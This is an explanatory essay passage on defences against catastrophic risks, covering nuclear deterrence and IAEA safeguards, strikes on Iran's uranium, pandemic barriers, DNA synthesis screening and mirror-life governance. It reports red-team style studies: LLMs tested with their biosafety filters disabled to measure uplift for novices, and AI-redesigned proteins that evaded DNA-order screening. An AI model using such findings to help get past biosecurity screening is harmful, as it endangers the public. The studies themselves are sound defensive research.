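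Funding is also uncertain. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, and Trump has asked for another $18 billion, which the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to come. Guetlein has told Congress that the final design might not include interceptors in orbit, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

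China is working on similar weapons. In October 2026 one of its satellites fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*. Nobody outside China seems to know whether the projectile hit the missile. American officials also worry that such weapons could shoot down satellites, which would make it harder to meet Nitze's other condition, that a defence must survive an attack on itself.

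### Deterrence in place of a shield

Guetlein's plan for 2028 is easier to defend as a support for deterrence than as a replacement for it. An enemy who could kill the American leadership by surprise might hope to escape retaliation, and protecting those leaders removes some of that hope. Deterrence requires much less advanced technology than a shield does. A country needs enough weapons that some would survive any first strike. Even a few could do such terrible damage that a modest chance of retaliation can outweigh anything the attacker might gain.

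Defending cities can weaken this arrangement. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after suffering a first strike, so the enemy has reason to fear it and build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002. The American Physical Society points out that a missile defence affects the arms race immediately but gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

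It is hard to judge how well deterrence has worked from the fact that no nuclear war has happened. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year it would be about 10 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it is consistent with 1 per cent a year, which would make war more likely than not over the next century. People would also be less likely to be alive to study the record if deterrence had failed.

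Deterrence is at least suited to nuclear-armed states. There are only nine of them, satellites can detect where a long-range missile was launched, and governments generally want to stay in power. None of this applies to the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who may be anonymous and willing to die. So far, the difficulty of getting fissile material has stopped them.

### Uranium and plutonium as a choke point

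Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is useless as a bomb's core. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1 per cent, so separating them takes a large industrial plant, nowadays usually one with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor and then extracted from the used fuel in a heavily shielded chemical plant. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult with trained scientists among its members, bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there. It never came close to building a nuclear weapon, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas instead.

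Attackers who stole fissile material would not have to make it, so keeping it from them depends on guarding existing stocks as well as on the difficulty of production. The largest publicly confirmed seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in Russia and Prague in 1994, were about three kilograms each. That is far less than a simple bomb needs, though the number of undetected thefts is unknown.

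Because the material comes from so few places, inspectors can watch those places instead of people, a principle that some writers would extend to advanced AI chips. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts the agency's safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that in 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and covered over 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days per facility.

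Safeguards start with a declaration. The state reports all its nuclear material and hands over the designs of its nuclear facilities, and inspectors visit to check that each building matches its plans. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At regular intervals staff measure everything on the site, and the agency compares the result with what the books predict:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

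A power station is easy to check because its fuel comes in solid assemblies that an inspector can count. A plant that handles powder or liquid is much harder to check, since every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, so an inspector could not detect the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs from the accounts alone.

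Inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms to show whether anybody has moved material between visits. During visits, they check the seals, compare the records with the material present, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also aims to detect the loss of that amount within a set time, based roughly on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

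| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

All of this covers what a state has declared. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement the agency introduced in 1997, helps inspectors look for undeclared material and activities. A state that accepts the protocol reports more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium that should not be there.

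The protocol is voluntary. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still assessing whether anything was undeclared. Some states with little or no nuclear material still have an old exemption that suspends their duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about them.

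### Two ways around the inspectors

Iraq is the reason the Additional Protocol exists. During the 1980s Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were secretly trying to enrich uranium at the time, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel under safeguards. The full extent of the work came out only after Iraq lost the war in 1991 and had to accept far more intrusive inspections.

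North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but inspectors detected a discrepancy when the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites, agreed in 1994 to freeze its programme, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection is useful only if other states can act on it. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to make that extremely dangerous.

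These failures show that controlling fissile material works much less well against a government than against a cult. A state has territory, can build its own plants and can order inspectors to leave. But deterrence can still restrain a state that gets past the inspectors. A group with no territory might be impossible to deter, but it would find an enrichment plant very hard to build or hide.

### Bombing nuclear sites

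On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha that had not yet started up. Defenders of the attack argue that Iraq would otherwise have used the reactor to make plutonium and might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt.

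The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before Israel attacked the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no determined weapons programme. On her account, the attack closed the plutonium route but made Iraq more determined to find another. Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret programme to enrich uranium, out of the inspectors' sight and with far more money and people. Enrichment was slower and harder than the plutonium route, but ten years later Iraq was close to a weapon.

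Bombing did not end that second programme either. Coalition aircraft attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, but the American air force's survey concluded that the attacks had little more than inconvenienced the programme, because planners did not know about much of it. Inspectors, backed by sanctions and the threat of more force, then found the hidden equipment and supervised its destruction. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. Force helped to end it mainly by compelling a defeated government to let the inspectors in.

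Iran had a larger programme and a record of concealment. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. By June 2025 Iran had a large declared stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States joined in. Twelve days of bombing severely damaged Iran's main enrichment sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

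The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day the first attack began. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. It has also already been through nearly all the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade, about 90 per cent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60 per cent, and only about 4 more to reach 90 per cent. A small hidden plant could therefore finish the enrichment, if Iran chose to and still had the uranium and enough centrifuges.

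Inspectors can no longer confirm whether Iran still has its highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew them from the country by the end of June 2025 for their safety. In July the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal was to check highly enriched uranium every month and that a check was already overdue. An agreement in Cairo that September let inspectors back into almost all the undamaged facilities, but Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told its board in November that Iran had still not reported on the bombed facilities or the material in them (IAEA, 2025).

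Access then got worse. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grossi expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites under an interim US-Iran deal. By September Iran was refusing routine inspections, which it called "materially impracticable" under continuing aggression, according to the state broadcaster's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (PressTV, 2026). That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in two decades. China and Russia voted against the referral and would probably veto new sanctions, according to *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (Indian Defense News, 2026).

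In late October 2026 Grossi told the Council that inspectors could work normally only at the Bushehr power station, Yeni Şafak reports. The agency cannot establish the current size, composition or location of the enriched stock, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency's figure of 440.9 kilograms was by then more than sixteen months old.

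The strikes have very probably delayed any Iranian bomb, since damaged enrichment plants take time to replace. Nobody has shown that they ended Iran's capability, and they have made what remains much harder to monitor. Iran had already limited the inspectors' work before the bombing, so the attacks are not the only cause. But a government that expects further attacks has good reason not to reveal where its uranium is, and Iran's objection to normal inspections in wartime will appeal to other states that fear being attacked next. In October 2026 Trump said he was still deciding whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". Another round of bombing could destroy Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium only if the attackers knew where it was, and unlike an enrichment plant, that much uranium could be moved on a single lorry.

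## Engineered pandemics

Iran can hide its 440 kilograms of uranium or divide it among several sites, but the amount will not grow by itself. A virus multiplies inside the people it infects, so an attacker would need only enough to infect the first few. Many writers therefore think attackers have an unusually large advantage in biology. Others think fairly cheap physical barriers could make even an engineered pandemic containable.

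*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) estimates that COVID-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, or about 0.25 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, 15 per cent, is sixty times that. But some known diseases kill a far larger share of the people or animals they infect than COVID-19 does. Gopal and colleagues expect that billions would die if one of the deadliest spread anywhere near as fast as the later variants of COVID-19.

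### Why the defence might lose

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that biology favours the attacker. Because a pathogen copies itself, a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. Developing a cure is slow and complicated, the damage multiplies in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. The paper concludes that governments must restrict access to AI systems that could help design biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It cites one study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

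Companies and governments took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people. For the next pandemic, the American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing the pathogen. The Omicron variant spread faster than that, infecting about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that scientists can already design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome. Faster design would therefore save little time, because most of the delay comes from testing, manufacturing and above all distribution. Esvelt also expects that competent attackers could find ways around publicly known medicines.

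Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions. In 2022, they did not know which virus to assemble, because nobody had publicly identified one likely to start a new pandemic. If somebody identified one, Bostrom's figure of one willing person in a million would imply about one attempt every 33 years, assuming each willing person tried once a year. That rate would rise as laboratory techniques spread. Esvelt reckons a typical advance reaches undergraduates in about five years and high-school students in twelve or thirteen.

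### Stopping infection before it starts

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is mainly about cures, which, unlike filters, have to match a particular pathogen. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defence against biological catastrophe, starts from the observation that a pathogen has to enter a human body before it can do any harm. Even an engineered pathogen cannot infect a person whose air contains none of it. The plan's pillars are protective equipment, barriers and sterilization in buildings, early warning, and rapid medical countermeasures, and only the last depends on knowing what the pathogen is.

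Barriers also have an advantage against disease that they lack against bombs, because even a mediocre barrier can end a pandemic if enough people are behind it. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Precautions lower this number to R. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Gopal and colleagues give an R₀ estimate of 2.79 for early COVID-19, so preventing 65 per cent of infections would have been enough to end it. A missile shield that stopped 65 per cent of warheads would leave the rest to destroy cities.

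Whether the attacker wins therefore depends on how far real equipment can lower R, and what it costs.

#### Respirators

In theory, an N95 mask blocks 95 per cent of fine particles. Gopal and colleagues report that in practice it blocks 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles when people wear it correctly and 57 to 86 per cent when they wear it loosely. Often people don't wear one at all. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and steady encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. The masks were cloth and surgical, and more than half the people still didn't wear one, so the trial is better evidence of how far persuasion can raise mask-wearing than of how well a good respirator protects people.

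A powered respirator avoids the problem of fit because a small fan pushes filtered air into a cover over the face, so air leaks out rather than in. With HEPA filters, the best standard type, it could reduce the risk of infection nearly 10,000-fold. In an extreme case described by Esvelt, somebody sharing a small room with a measles patient might breathe in 10,000 infectious units. Perfect equipment, worn perfectly, would let through between one and six. Existing models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want one that costs about $200, needs no training and leaves the face visible, but nobody sells one yet.

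Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who has run biosecurity grants at the funder Open Philanthropy and promotes the four-pillars plan, prefers a simpler device, the reusable rubber respirator. He says these could cost $5 to $10 each and reduce exposure a hundredfold, or 10,000-fold when both people in a conversation wear one. Gopal and colleagues doubt that most users would get even a tenfold reduction, because a tight mask needs individual fitting. They also cite evidence that more than 90 per cent of people who wear tight masks for long periods get headaches or skin reactions. If they are right about the fit, exposure would fall about a hundredfold when both people wear one, which is still far more protection than most people had in 2020.

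Either version is cheap by military standards. Esvelt calculates that about 10 per cent of Americans keep food, water, power, policing and health care going. Equipping these 34 million workers at $200 each would cost $6.8 billion, less than 1 per cent of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a national missile defence. Everyone else could stay at home until more respirators arrived. Infections would continue for a while, but society would keep running if the workers trusted the equipment enough to turn up.

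#### Filtered air

Filters and ventilation protect people who have taken no precautions. In a room where the air mixes well, the share of airborne pathogen that remains after adding a cleaner is roughly

remaining share = v / (v + c)

where v is the number of times an hour that the room already clears its own air and c is the number that the cleaner adds. A classroom with two air changes an hour and filters worth another six would have a quarter as much pathogen in the air as before. Airliners manage more than 20 changes an hour, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 on board than in most other indoor spaces.

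A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars, but upgrading a whole building to the standard of an aircraft is expensive and often noisy. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found about 74 per cent less transmission in those with mechanical ventilation. The study was observational, so schools that have it may also differ in other ways.

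#### Far-ultraviolet light

Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light damages skin and eyes. Light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometres also kills microbes, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, so a ceiling lamp can shine on an occupied room. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) found that such lamps added the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour to the chamber's existing three. By the formula above, 3/187, or 1.6 per cent, of the bacteria would remain, which matches the measured result.

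Cleaning the air doesn't guarantee fewer infections. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had tested whether far-ultraviolet lamps reduce transmission between people. The closest evidence comes from older kinds of ultraviolet lamp. For *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, Escombe, Moore and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in a Lima hospital to guinea pigs. The disease infected 35 per cent of the animals without lamps and 9.5 per cent of those with them. The caged animals breathed only the air piped to them, whereas people move between places. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of germicidal lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent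 lower with the lamps, a difference that could be due to chance.

Exposure limits also restrict how quickly ultraviolet light can disinfect air. Esvelt reports that each one or two millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the pathogens. An American professional body allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin, which, spread over eight hours, would remove 90 per cent every minute or two. The main international limit is 23, which would lengthen that to between 20 and 40 minutes. Neither is quick enough to protect somebody from a cough across a table. Esvelt thinks much higher doses may turn out to be safe, but says this needs more studies, including of eyes and skin microbes.

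He put the cost of the lamps in 2022 at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres. If each office worker has ten square metres, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year. Common infections cost American employers and the wider economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so at those prices the lamps would have to prevent at least half of these losses to pay for themselves. Lamps have become cheaper since, and efficient LEDs could cut the cost much further.

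#### Early warning from sewage

A pathogen must multiply to cause a pandemic, and its genetic material multiplies with it. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage from airports or aircraft, without deciding in advance what to look for, and search for any fragment whose share grows exponentially from week to week. Esvelt estimates that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at the world's main air hubs could cost tens of millions. This sequencing is monitoring in the sense used earlier, but it doesn't identify which passenger was ill.

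Early warning prevents infections only indirectly, by giving people more time to respond. Suppose that infections double every three days, and that sewage monitoring triggers an alert when one person in 100,000 has caught the disease, whereas doctors would notice it at one in 1,000. That hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, so the alert comes about 20 days earlier. This is long enough to hand out stockpiled respirators, but far too short to make a vaccine.

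Most field evidence so far comes from searches for known viruses. *Early Detection of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Variants Using Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance at Four US Airports* (Wegrzyn, Appiah et al., 2022) describes a programme that tested arriving passengers who volunteered. It found one new variant of COVID-19 a week before anyone else in the United States reported it, and a second 43 days before. Searching sewage for an unknown pathogen is harder, because the pathogen's genetic fragments are a tiny part of the sample and most of the expense is in sequencing the rest.

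### Two layers, and where they fail

The following example shows how two imperfect barriers could stop a pandemic. Its percentages are assumptions, chosen to be favourable without being absurd. Suppose that 20 per cent of infections happen at home, where nobody wears a mask or cleans the air. Everywhere else, filters and lamps prevent 60 per cent of infections. People also wear masks for 80 per cent of their contacts outside the home, and a mask blocks 80 per cent of the pathogen, so masks prevent 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If the two layers work independently, then

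R = R₀ × [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.64)] ≈ 0.315 × R₀

| R₀ | Clean air only | Masks only | Both | Perfect protection everywhere except at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 (early COVID-19) | 1.45 | 1.36 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.12 | 2.93 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| 15 (about as contagious as measles) | 7.80 | 7.32 | 4.73 | 3.00 |

Neither layer alone would have stopped early COVID-19, but together they bring R down to 0.88. Each person infected at the start then leads to about eight cases in total, including the first, since 1/(1 − 0.88) is roughly 8. An attacker could still cause harm by infecting more people at the start, but the harm would grow only in proportion to the number initially infected. The pathogen would then be more like Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb, which endangers civilization only if hundreds of separate attacks succeed.

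But the margin is thin. If people wore masks for 40 per cent of their contacts instead of 80, R would be 1.17 and the outbreak would grow. If clean air prevented only 9 per cent of infections, as in the Australian care homes, R would be 1.29.

These barriers fail badly against a disease as contagious as measles. The last column shows why better equipment in public places would not be enough. With a fifth of infections happening at home, even perfect protection elsewhere cannot contain a disease with an R₀ above 5. The model slightly overestimates household spread, since a virus soon runs out of people to infect in one home. Families could also wear respirators at home or separate the sick, but they would have to do so for weeks, including while eating and sleeping. Esvelt likewise expects that today's far-ultraviolet lamps would fail to contain a new disease that spread like measles.

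### Controlling access to synthetic DNA

If barriers cannot stop every pathogen, the number of people able to make one becomes important. Bengio and colleagues consider synthetic DNA probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. Those companies are a choke point, and some already screen their orders. Software compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, and staff look into doubtful matches. They may also check the customer's identity and whether the order has a legitimate purpose.

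DNA is much harder to control than uranium. Many companies make it, and laboratories use it for ordinary research every day and can increasingly print their own on desktop machines. There is also no equivalent of the 25-kilogram significant quantity, because a virus copies itself. In 2022 the companies that had voluntarily agreed to screen supplied about 80 per cent of the market, but nobody continuously checked that they kept to the agreement. Esvelt, who has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of the free screening foundation SecureDNA, estimates that secure, universal screening would reduce unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. If he is right, screening could cancel the effect of the relevant skills spreading from 30,000 people to three million. It would have much less effect on a well-equipped laboratory that can make its own DNA, so he also wants desktop machines to work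 only when connected to an up-to-date screening service.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that the screening software in use could not reliably recognize dangerous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on an update before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions judged most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of those proteins would have functioned.

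Software for screening DNA orders has advanced faster than the law. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers or the companies themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring sellers to screen, as part of a Biotech Act that needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain's October 2024 guidance asks companies to screen orders and customers but does not compel them.

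Screening also depends on knowing what to screen for, and publishing a list of dangerous viruses would help attackers as well as companies. Esvelt therefore wants governments to agree not to do research that identifies new pandemic viruses, similar to the treaties against nuclear tests. He also proposes that intelligence agencies watch for contacts between people with the necessary skills and groups that want to cause mass death. This surveillance would cover far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon.

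### How much AI helps a beginner

The estimate of 30,000 capable people would soon be out of date if AI could teach the skills to anybody. Test results suggest it might. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

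Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same question in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which used safe materials to model the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

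| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often recommended wrong sequences or materials, and beginners could not recognise these errors.

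The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline figure suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also now more than a year old. Most participants used versions from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh of the eight weeks. However, a real attacker would have faced more obstacles than the participants did, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

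Nine of the 153 near-beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. Laboratory work is hard enough to delay most people, but a determined group could keep trying for longer. Models of that generation would help by a factor of 2.6 at most, which is small compared with the hundredfold reduction Esvelt expects from screening.

AI may help people who already know some biology more than it helps beginners, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the policy researcher Richard Moulange in January 2026, cites research by Anthropic in which AI made biologists with doctorates meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks, and the gain grew with each generation of models. Since Esvelt's 30,000 have this kind of background, AI could raise their chance of success even if it brought no beginners up to their level.

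### The diseases that barriers would miss

Hardening would work best against a disease that spreads through the air, makes people visibly ill within days and is no more contagious than early COVID-19. With clean air in public buildings and stockpiled respirators, a rich country could plausibly stop such a disease, whether or not it was engineered. Against a disease as contagious as measles, respirators could probably keep essential workers alive and the electricity on, but many other people would catch it at home. That would be a catastrophe, but the country would still have the laboratories and factories to make a vaccine.

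A disease that caused no serious symptoms for years would be much harder to resist. Gopal and colleagues point out that few people would wear a respirator, and few politicians would order a lockdown, before people became seriously ill. Filters and lamps would work even if people doubted the threat, but they would have to be in place already. Sequencing might reveal the threat early, but scientists would then have to persuade the public that it was real. Clean air would not stop diseases that spread by touch, sex or insects, though these usually spread more slowly.

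Protection would not arrive everywhere at once. *The Four Pillars* suggests that its first three measures might be widely available by the end of 2027, which is very optimistic given that governments have barely begun to buy the equipment. Esvelt doubts that adequate defences will reach all of humanity even in the medium term. Screening and restraint in research are therefore needed at least until these defences are in place, and may be needed permanently for the most contagious and the slowest diseases. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the whole plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, which would leave up to half to other measures.

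All these barriers also depend on people being the main source of infection. An organism that could live and multiply in soil and water, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria might, would keep infecting people even if no one passed it on.

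## Mirror bacteria and the decision not to build them

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and several scientists who once hoped to make one now want to prevent anyone from doing so. They are attempting what Bill Joy called relinquishment, probably at least ten years before the organism could exist. Little would be lost by giving up the organism itself, but there is a harder dispute about useful research that leads towards it.

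Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that kill bacteria, might fail against such an organism because they depend on molecules fitting together. It could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems.

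### How the researchers changed their minds

In 1992, after chemists had made the first mirror-image protein, a letter in *Science* pointed out that ordinary life could not attack mirror life. The letter said that anyone hoping to create mirror life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started", a passage Smith (2025) read to a workshop in *Opening remarks*. Few biologists pursued the point, because mirror life seemed a distant prospect.

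Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. A team that included the biochemist Kate Adamala won grants of about $4 million that year, according to Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*. Chinese and German public funders also supported mirror biology.

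Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began to fund Esvelt's research on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A larger group, including Adamala, spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat, but ended up publishing the *Science* article in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The article's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people whose long-term ambition had been to build a mirror bacterium.

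"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. It said that funders should refuse to pay for research with that goal and that the authorities should not permit it. It also called for preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. It opposed new limits on the chemical synthesis of mirror molecules for other purposes and said most research on synthetic cells should continue.

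### Promises, money and law

Discussion spread quickly in 2025. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent mirror life, Zadeh reports. In June, more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle News. In September, a workshop in Manchester discussed where to set limits, and the US National Academies held another on the stages of research at which controls might apply. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) notes that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

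UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, proposed a global forum to define red lines. Researchers and biosecurity specialists met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news.

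None of these bodies can forbid an experiment, and the current restraint is mainly voluntary. Adamala and others have given up the goal of building mirror bacteria, and in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers pursuing it. But a researcher who disagrees with this consensus can ignore it.

Researchers can less easily ignore a refusal to fund their work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies have said they will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism. But governments paid for much of the earlier work, so a refusal by charities leaves the largest sources of money available. Cuéllar and colleagues want pledges from as many public and private funders as possible, since researchers could otherwise look for a funder who hasn't made one.

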